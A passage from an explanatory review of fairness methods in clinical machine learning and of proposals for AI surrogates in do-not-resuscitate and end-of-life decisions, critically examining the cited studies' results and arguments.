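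One proposal was a "fairness threshold", a single cut-off for everyone, chosen to make performance vary as little as possible between the groups and the whole population. The team first found the best cut-off for each group and for everyone together, using Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). They then compared these cut-offs and their average, median, minimum and maximum. With two sexes, only four of these candidates are distinct. Restricting the search has one advantage. The formal definition does not require the model to perform well, so an unrestricted search could choose a cut-off that flags nobody, which gives every group a recall of zero and therefore perfect parity. Changing the threshold cannot narrow a gap in AUC, because AUC does not depend on the threshold.

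### Dropping gender, race or age

The paper concludes that removing protected features can reduce unfairness without hurting performance. Its main example is a random forest trained on the MIMIC data with and without gender. Removing gender cut the gap in AUC between men and women by about a third, and overall AUC hardly changed. But in another set of results for the same task, in the appendix, the random forest's gap grew.

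| AUC gap between men and women | With gender | Without gender |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, main text | 0.0184 | 0.0118 |
| Random forest, appendix | 0.0080 | 0.0114 |
| XGBoost, appendix | 0.0146 | 0.0148 |
| Logistic regression, appendix | 0.0180 | 0.0178 |

The authors do not explain why the two random forest results differ. Both changes are small enough to be chance, and the authors say the difference in their main example is not statistically significant. In the appendix, removing gender, race or age increased the variance in AUC between groups in six of nine comparisons. Results for precision and recall were somewhat better but still mixed. For example, removing gender from the logistic regression model widened the gap in recall between men and women from 2.2 to 3.6 percentage points.

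Using variance as the measure also makes changes look bigger than they are. With two groups, the variance is half the square of the gap between them, so the main example shows a 59% drop in variance but only a 36% drop in the gap. The reported drop in variance was typically 10% to 30%, which for two groups means the gap narrowed by only 5% to 16%.

### Oversampling, and fairness by levelling down

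The team also tried oversampling, which repeats records from small groups until every group is the same size in the training data. They recommend it for groups with too few patients, but their results for race are evidence against that recommendation.

| | AUC before | AUC after | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.7066 | 0.6944 | 0.000279 | 0.000441 |
| Random forest | 0.6951 | 0.6887 | 0.000215 | 0.000318 |
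| Logistic regression | 0.6557 | 0.6436 | 0.000169 | 0.000331 |

After oversampling, all three models became less accurate and less even across groups, probably because copying the records of a few patients adds no new information about their group. The paper labels these figures as results for the diabetes data, but that dataset has no race column, and the figures before oversampling match the appendix results for MIMIC. They are almost certainly results for length of stay.

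Yuan and colleagues also conclude from this table that an accurate model is not necessarily a fair one, because XGBoost had both the highest AUC and the highest variance by race. But the appendix shows that choosing logistic regression, which had smaller racial differences, would give every racial group worse predictions, and it is hard to see who would benefit. XGBoost's lowest AUC for any racial group was about 0.69, for Black patients, while logistic regression's highest was about 0.67. The ranking also changes with the protected feature, since logistic regression had the widest gap between men and women in the appendix.

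### Proxy features

Removing a protected feature may achieve little if other inputs carry the same information. The tutorials list insurance status, postcode, marital status, costs of care and some diagnoses, such as HIV, as possible proxies. A surname and a postcode together can be enough to infer race.

Yuan and colleagues tested removing the proxies too. On the thyroid data, they took the features that mattered most to the model, up to five, and removed those closely correlated with sex or age. Performance fell and the gaps between groups grew. Without the proxies for sex, precision dropped from 0.964 to 0.953 for women and hardly changed for men. Without the proxies for age, it dropped from 0.954 to 0.930 for patients up to 40, who already had the least accurate predictions.

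The paper concludes that removing such features does not help fairness "in general", which is too much to infer from one dataset on which the models were nearly perfect. The design also makes a poor outcome likely, because removing the most important features will hurt almost any model. A better test would compare this with removing equally important features unrelated to sex. Still, the result illustrates a real difficulty, since a blood test that differs between men and women may also reveal thyroid disease, and its correlation with sex is no reason to discard it. Gao and colleagues make the same point about protected features themselves, such as age in predicting sepsis.

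The authors described the work as a proof of concept and planned to repeat it in a large Midwestern hospital system. No results from that study appear to have been published.

### The software

The group also released its measurements in FairMLHealth, a free Python package that compares models or protected features side by side and breaks performance down by group. For yes-or-no predictions, it reports differences and ratios between groups in the share flagged, the error rates used in equalized odds, and precision. For predictions of a quantity, such as days in hospital, it compares average predictions and average errors. It also scores consistency, a version of individual fairness that checks whether each patient's prediction resembles those of the most similar patients. It does not measure counterfactual fairness or what clinicians do with the predictions.

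The package highlights values outside a default "fair" range, which is 0.8 to 1.2 for ratios and −0.1 to 0.1 for differences. The lower limit for ratios comes from the four-fifths rule, a 1978 US guideline on discrimination in hiring. The invented screening example would pass on equalized odds, but the ratio of people flagged (0.64) and the ratio of precision (0.63) would fall below the range.

Allen warns that ratios are misleading when the rates are small. If a model flags 2% of one group and 3% of another, the ratio is far outside the range, although the difference is only one percentage point. She therefore advises looking at both the ratio and the difference. That is sensible, but for rare outcomes such as death within a year, the two measures will often lead to different conclusions, and a one-point difference could still mean that one group receives a third less help.

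The range for ratios is also flawed because its upper limit is 1.2, while the reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25. If a model flags 41% of one group and 50% of the other, the ratio is 0.82 or 1.22 depending on which group comes first, so the same model could pass or fail. The defaults are best treated as prompts to look closer. Users should also check combinations of features, since a model can look fair for women and for Black patients while being unfair to Black women. The package can do this by splitting its tables into cohorts, provided each cohort has enough patients.

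### Does fairness cost accuracy and explanation?

The tutorials present fairness, performance and explainability as competing goals, and the 2021 version adds risk as a fourth. Ahmad and colleagues argue that a model trained to be both accurate and fair will usually be less accurate than one trained only for accuracy. They connect this to beneficence, the duty to do what is best for the patient, because lower accuracy could harm people in every group.

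The slides make a weaker case for a conflict between fairness and explanation. The argument is that explainability often comes at the expense of performance, and that fairness therefore behaves similarly. But two goals can each reduce accuracy without conflicting with each other, and Rudin disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. The slides also cite research by Jabbari and colleagues, which is evidence against any general rule because it found four different patterns, depending on how the protected feature, the other features and the outcome were correlated.

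Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, examined whether making a model fairer changes its explanations. They trained four kinds of model to predict urinary tract infections in young children, rearrest, and major bleeding in patients on blood thinners. They retrained each model with a penalty for violating equalized odds between Black and non-Black people, and compared the features' Shapley value rankings before and after.

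The infection models, which were tested on only 387 patients, performed much worse when made fairer. The largest gap in error rates fell from between 0.29 and 0.54 to between 0.03 and 0.16, but XGBoost's accuracy dropped from 0.75 to 0.62. The neural network nearly equalized its error rates by flagging almost nobody, which cut its recall from 0.52 to 0.01. Three of the four rearrest models lost only one or two points of accuracy.

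The results for the bleeding models deserve little weight, even though the models seemed to lose almost nothing. Only about 560 of the 24,468 patients (2.3%) had a major bleed, yet the logistic regression's published scores imply that roughly half of the 15,959 test cases were bleeds. Most of these must have been copies or synthetic cases. If versions of the same patient appeared in both the training and test data, that would explain why the other three models reached accuracies of 0.98 or 0.99.

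The explanations did change, and they changed least for the simplest model. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking of features, logistic regression scored between 0.89 and 0.97, while the neural network scored as low as 0.57 on the infection data. Anderson and Visweswaran mark many of the rankings as significantly different, but their test only checks for any relationship between two rankings. With seven features, it can fail to confirm a relationship even between very similar rankings, and one pair they mark as different scored 0.93. They also do not report how much retraining the models without the fairness penalty would change the rankings.

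When a model's predictions change, its explanations should change too, so a changed explanation is not necessarily a worse one. The study therefore does not support the tutorials' claim that fairness and explainability conflict. If anything, it supports using interpretable models, whose explanations were the most stable when the researchers enforced fairness.

Explanations are also a poor way to check for unfairness. Teredesai and colleagues describe an experiment by Dimanov and colleagues, who retrained a model so that a protected feature appeared unimportant in LIME and Shapley explanations while its predictions stayed nearly the same.

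## Fairness when an AI speaks for a dying patient

Most of the fairness measures in the tutorials need a true outcome to compare with the prediction, such as whether a patient was readmitted to hospital. An AI surrogate has no such outcome, because an incapacitated patient can't say whether its estimate of their wishes is right. KenSci's 2018 mortality model was easier to check, because its predictions could be compared with whether patients died.

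*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) applies the standard definitions of fairness to do-not-resuscitate (DNR) orders, which tell staff not to attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart or breathing stops. The paper is conceptual and uses imagined hospital cases instead of experiments.

### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

When a patient cannot decide and has left no instructions, clinicians in most US states turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. If nobody knows what that would be, the surrogate should choose what is best for the patient.

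Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, pooled 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

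Ahmad cites this figure but treats the average as an upper limit, writing that accuracy rarely exceeds 68%. In a review of dementia studies, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, the median accuracy was 71% and results ranged from 33% to 100%. All these percentages measure surrogates' agreement with what patients said about hypothetical illnesses. Nobody knows how often surrogates are right in real illnesses, when stress may make them less accurate.

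A crude rule that uses no information about the individual can predict patients' treatment wishes as accurately as their surrogates do. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

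That result encouraged people to think software could do the job, but it also illustrates the danger for minorities. In a survey the team used, 75% of adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that predicts refusal for everyone would be wrong about all of the other 25%. If most of them belonged to a few religious communities, the rule's 75% accuracy would hide an almost complete failure for those communities.

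### The standard definitions applied to DNR orders

Demographic parity would require an AI surrogate to recommend DNR orders at the same rate for every racial group. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have such orders. Ahmad points to mistrust, poor communication and differing values as possible reasons, and argues that forcing the rates to match could erase real differences in what people want.

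Suppose 60 of every 100 patients in one group would want a DNR order, and 40 of every 100 in another. A perfect surrogate would recommend 60 orders in the first group and 40 in the second. A surrogate that had to recommend 50 in each would give at least 10 patients in the second group an order they did not want, and would fail to recommend one for at least 10 in the first group who did.

Ahmad therefore wants audits that separate bias from genuine difference. Preferences shaped by mistrust are hard to classify this way. A woman might want every possible treatment because she suspects that doctors give up early on Black patients. Her preference is real, but injustice helped to form it. Substituted judgment seems to require a surrogate to honour it anyway. The paper does not discuss such a case.

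The training data raise a more basic problem, because a DNR order shows what the hospital did, which may not be what the patient wanted. The review *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences agreed with the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. A model trained on such orders could reproduce them equally well for every race and still misrepresent many patients, much as the algorithm that predicted costs failed to identify need. Ahmad suggests that each DNR note record who began the discussion, in what language, and whether an interpreter or relatives were present. Auditors could use these details to find suspect orders, but not to learn what the patient would have said.

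Individual fairness depends on deciding which patients are similar, which is especially hard here. Two patients may have the same age, diagnosis and prognosis, while one cares most about deciding for herself and the other about a religious or family duty. Ahmad would give the model recorded spiritual preferences and remarks about comfort. In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, he and his colleagues tried to make models fairer by removing protected features. Religion is usually a protected feature too, so it matters how the model uses it. A patient's own statement of faith is evidence about her, but guessing her wishes from what other members of her religion chose is stereotyping, even if the guess is often right.

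Ahmad objects to counterfactual fairness, which imagines the same patient with a different race, because identity can't be separated from the rest of a person's life. He prefers a version that lets race affect the prediction through cultural values but not through poor record-keeping. That version still needs a causal diagram, which people can disagree about, as discussed in the tutorials.

People's wishes change as an illness progresses, so a model trained on old statements may make what Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error. He therefore adds a requirement, missing from the tutorials, that patients be able to revise what the system holds about them and that each statement carry a date.

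### How sure a DNR recommendation should be

Ahmad objects to equalized odds because it treats wrong and missed DNR recommendations alike. A wrong recommendation can irreversibly deny someone life-saving treatment, whereas clinicians or relatives can still review a missed one. He proposes training the model with a heavier penalty for wrong DNR recommendations, but does not suggest a figure.

A short calculation shows what a given penalty would mean in practice. Let *p* be the probability that the patient would want a DNR order, and suppose that a wrong recommendation is *c* times as bad as a missed one. Recommending the order then has an expected cost of *c*(1 − *p*), and not recommending it has an expected cost of *p*. The recommendation is justified only if

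$$p > c(1-p), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, *c* is 1 and the system should recommend the order when the probability is above 0.5. If a wrong order is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.9, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99.

The threshold protects patients only if the probabilities are accurate for their group. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.92 to patients in two groups, but only 80% of those in one group would want the order. One in five of these patients would then get a wrong recommendation, instead of about one in twelve, even though the hospital applied the same threshold to everyone.

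A heavier penalty also does not replace equalized odds. Ahmad is right that a hospital needs more than equalized odds, which does not set how much weight each of the two errors gets. But a penalty could cut wrong recommendations to 2% in one group and 6% in another, and only a comparison between groups would reveal the gap.

Choosing *c* is also difficult. Both errors are reversible until the patient's heart stops, since staff can cancel a DNR order at any time before then. After that, a missed order can also do serious harm. The review of very old patients cites research in which most seriously ill people rated depending on a breathing tube or feeding tube to live as equal to or worse than death. A wrong order is probably still the worse error for most people, because doctors can withdraw treatment from a patient who survives but cannot revive one who has died. But *c* differs from person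 to person, so an AI surrogate would have to estimate how much each patient feared either mistake, as well as which treatment the patient preferred.

### Islamic, Confucian and Western accounts

The calculation assumes that the patient's preference should decide the matter. Ahmad argues this assumption belongs mainly to Western bioethics, in which a good surrogate is a neutral proxy who carries out the patient's choice. In other traditions, the people at the bedside face different questions.

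In his account, Islamic ethics grounds fairness in divine justice (*adl*) and mercy (*rahmah*). Life is a trust from God (*amana*), so people look after their lives but do not own them. Decisions about resuscitation must balance looking after life with accepting what God has decreed. Family and physicians reach these decisions together through consultation (*shura*), considering the patient's own preference within an Islamic framework.

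Ahmad writes that AI surrogates in Muslim settings should "encode such values" but does not explain how. Some requirements follow fairly directly from the values. If life is a trust, even a perfect prediction of the patient's preference would not settle the treatment decision, so the system should offer its prediction as one consideration among several. To respect consultation, it must also inform a group of people early enough for them to talk, and leave the decision to them. But the values do not decide any particular DNR order. Stewardship may favour treatment where acceptance of God's decree favours letting the patient die, and a programmer could not resolve that conflict by choosing a number.

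Ahmad is more pessimistic about preference prediction in *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026). In Sunni law, he writes, three people have separate duties: the guardian (*wali*) protects the patient's welfare as the law understands it, the physician holds a trust that does not depend on what the patient or family prefers, and a jurist advises in complex cases. The guardian asks what Islamic law requires and what would serve the patient, and Ahmad says no model trained on preferences can answer those questions. Islamic ethics also requires that a person be answerable before God for each serious act, and he argues that an algorithm's recommendation obscures who that person is.

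Most of the 2026 paper is about software that looks for hidden signs of consciousness in unresponsive patients. In its main example, the software reports an 87% probability that a patient has irreversibly lost integrated brain function and a 13% probability that some activity remains. Under the principle of precaution (*ihtiyat*), unresolved doubt about whether someone is alive must count in favour of life. A doctor might use discretion about a vague clinical impression, but would have to justify withdrawing treatment when the 13% figure is on record. Engineers usually regard reporting uncertainty as a safeguard, but here it could make it harder to permit withdrawing treatment.

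That point is original and plausible, although Ahmad gives no source for his claim that hospitals are increasingly evaluating such software for use in brain-death protocols. Muslim scholars also disagree about whether brain death is death at all. The principle is hard to apply to DNR orders because it concerns doubt about whether a patient is alive, and a patient who needs a DNR decision is certainly alive. Ahmad's argument that a decision nobody can explain "cannot be adjudicated within Islamic legal process" does apply to DNR orders, and it gives hospitals a religious reason to prefer interpretable models.

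The 2025 paper presents fairness in Confucian ethics as harmony in relationships. People act well by fulfilling their roles as child, parent or physician, and families usually decide together. Ahmad suggests that an AI surrogate might therefore help relatives negotiate instead of predicting a single preference. This is a real alternative to the Western design, but his evidence for how families decide at the end of life is a study of autonomy among Chinese adolescents. In *What might Confucius say?*, Jecker, Nie and Ho (2026) examine the question in more detail, including a case in which a digital double of a comatose patient helps with a surrogate's decision. They recommend proceeding with caution.

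Ahmad also covers Hindu, Buddhist and Indigenous ethics, each in a few sentences, and concludes that all these traditions understand fairness as a matter of relationships. They agree partly because his conclusion is very general. A daughter may think her father's wishes are decisive while her brother thinks the family should decide. Both care about relationships, but they disagree about what to do. His proposal to adapt systems to local values has a similar difficulty, because hospitals would have to decide which tradition a patient belongs to, and many patients depart from the one they were born into.

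### Predicting from the patient's own words

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a predictor that used surveys to link treatment preferences to traits such as age, education and religion, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Critics objected that other people's preferences are the wrong basis for a decision about an individual patient. One response is to build the model from that patient's own data. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that predictors could be useful even if a strong version of the objection is correct.

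*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed to meet the objection with a large language model trained further on material from the patient. This could include health records, emails, questionnaire answers, or even browsing histories, ideally with permission given in advance. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how strongly, and how they would want others to make the decision. Earp and colleagues argue that it would reflect the patient's own values and could ease the burden on relatives.

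Ahmad agrees that individual models would represent minority values much better than population models would. The plan to predict how patients want others to decide also weakens his later contrast with Islamic law. A devout Muslim may well want her guardian to consult a jurist, and a model could predict that wish, though it could not replace the jurist.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) raises a dilemma for the personalised model. If the patient's records contain a clear statement about treatment, relatives should read the statement itself, with its date and context. If they contain nothing relevant, the model will rely on patterns from its general training, though its output will seem to reflect the patient's own views. She proposes software that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, sorted by whether they support or oppose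 the treatment.

The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because many weak hints might together support a prediction that no single statement would. But the model would have to learn from other people how those hints relate to treatment choices, which raises the same objection the model was meant to answer. Retrieval also fits better with what Ahmad and his colleagues wrote about explanation in 2018. A relative can check a dated email that the system retrieves, whereas a language model can give a convincing reason for its prediction even if that reason did not influence the prediction.

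Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, doubt that even good data would be enough. Healthy people often predict that life with a serious disability would be unbearable, but many who become disabled find it better than they expected. A model trained on statements they made while healthy would repeat the mistake. It might also make decisions harder for families. In their example, a woman's children think dialysis would no longer help her, the software recommends it, and they are left wondering whether Facebook posts from three years ago should count for more than what they have seen.

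In reply, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) compares the predictor with current practice, in which relatives also rely on old conversations and some patients have no relatives. This comparison is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty. It does less to address the worry about unfairness, because a predictor could match relatives on average and still do worse for people who left little writing or whose views are rare in the general training data.

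There is little direct evidence so far. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether people would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. All three of their models did better than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. That figure does not show how many of the errors were wrong do-not-resuscitate recommendations or who would have received them. With a threshold of 0.9, a model of this quality might have to withhold a recommendation for many patients.

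Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 people to train an AI agent as their proxy for care planning and found 86.7% agreement with it. The sample is tiny, and people's agreement with an agent they have just trained is weaker evidence than a blind prediction. But the participants could still correct the agent, which an incapacitated patient cannot do. Ahmad similarly writes that AI surrogates should help patients explore their values before a crisis. That use avoids much of the problem of checking predictions and seems easier to defend than first consulting the system when the patient is unconscious.

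### Safeguards and the 5% audit

If hospitals do use such a system at the bedside, Ahmad insists that people make the decision. Clinicians and an ethics body would review every recommendation, relatives could contest it, and an appeal would trigger a formal discussion. A record would show whether staff accepted, changed or rejected the system's advice. As in his 2018 work, he would fit explanations to the reader, and he would present them as a conversation. In his example, the software cites notes recording that the patient preferred comfort and wanted to avoid ventilation, gives a 90% probability that comfort care matches her wishes, and offers to show the evidence.

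Human review may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues point out that US courts prefer substituted judgment to best interests when it is available, so a clinical team might feel bound by software presented as providing it. Wendler described a milder version to the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck, in which the team would tell the family what the tool predicts and plan to follow it unless they had reason to think the patient would want something else. This spares relatives from feeling wholly responsible but puts the burden on them to object, which may be hardest for those who speak little English or distrust the hospital.

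In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 experienced surrogates, and 21 supported the idea of a predictor. But they thought surrogates should control how decisions are made, and some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care or that the tools would be biased against minorities. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, critics from neuro-intensive care argue that existing proposals neglect the setting, timing and relationships involved in decisions about severe brain injury. Because some of these decisions cannot wait, an appeal to an ethics committee could also be too slow.

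Ahmad's proposed audit is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. One measure he suggests is a gap in outcomes of less than 5% between demographic groups. He does not say where the figure comes from or whether it means percentage points. In the invented example, the perfect surrogate has a gap of 20 points and fails the audit. The surrogate that recommends 50 orders in each group passes, although it overrides the wishes of at least 10 patients in each. Ahmad warned against this outcome when he rejected demographic parity.

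Read charitably, Ahmad means that a gap above 5% should prompt an investigation, which fits his call for audits that look for causes. But a hospital with a numerical target will be tempted to meet it. A better measure would compare recommendations with patients' wishes within each group, and he does list error rates by group. Those wishes are hard to know, however. Earp and colleagues suggest asking competent people about hypothetical cases, and comparing predictions with what patients said shortly before they lost capacity. Error rates for small groups would still be uncertain. If a system recommended a DNR order for 5 of 100 patients who did not want one, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

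Ahmad calls for clinical trials and simulations to test his framework. He listed Harborview Medical Center as an affiliation on the 2025 paper, but neither that paper nor the 2026 one reports a trial with Harborview patients. He wrote in October 2025 that no AI surrogate was in clinical use, and in April 2026 Earp and colleagues were still working on a full prototype of their own proposal. At the end of the 2025 paper, he says he is not endorsing these systems and that hospitals should not use them if the evidence shows they are unsafe, untrustworthy or incompatible with human dignity.
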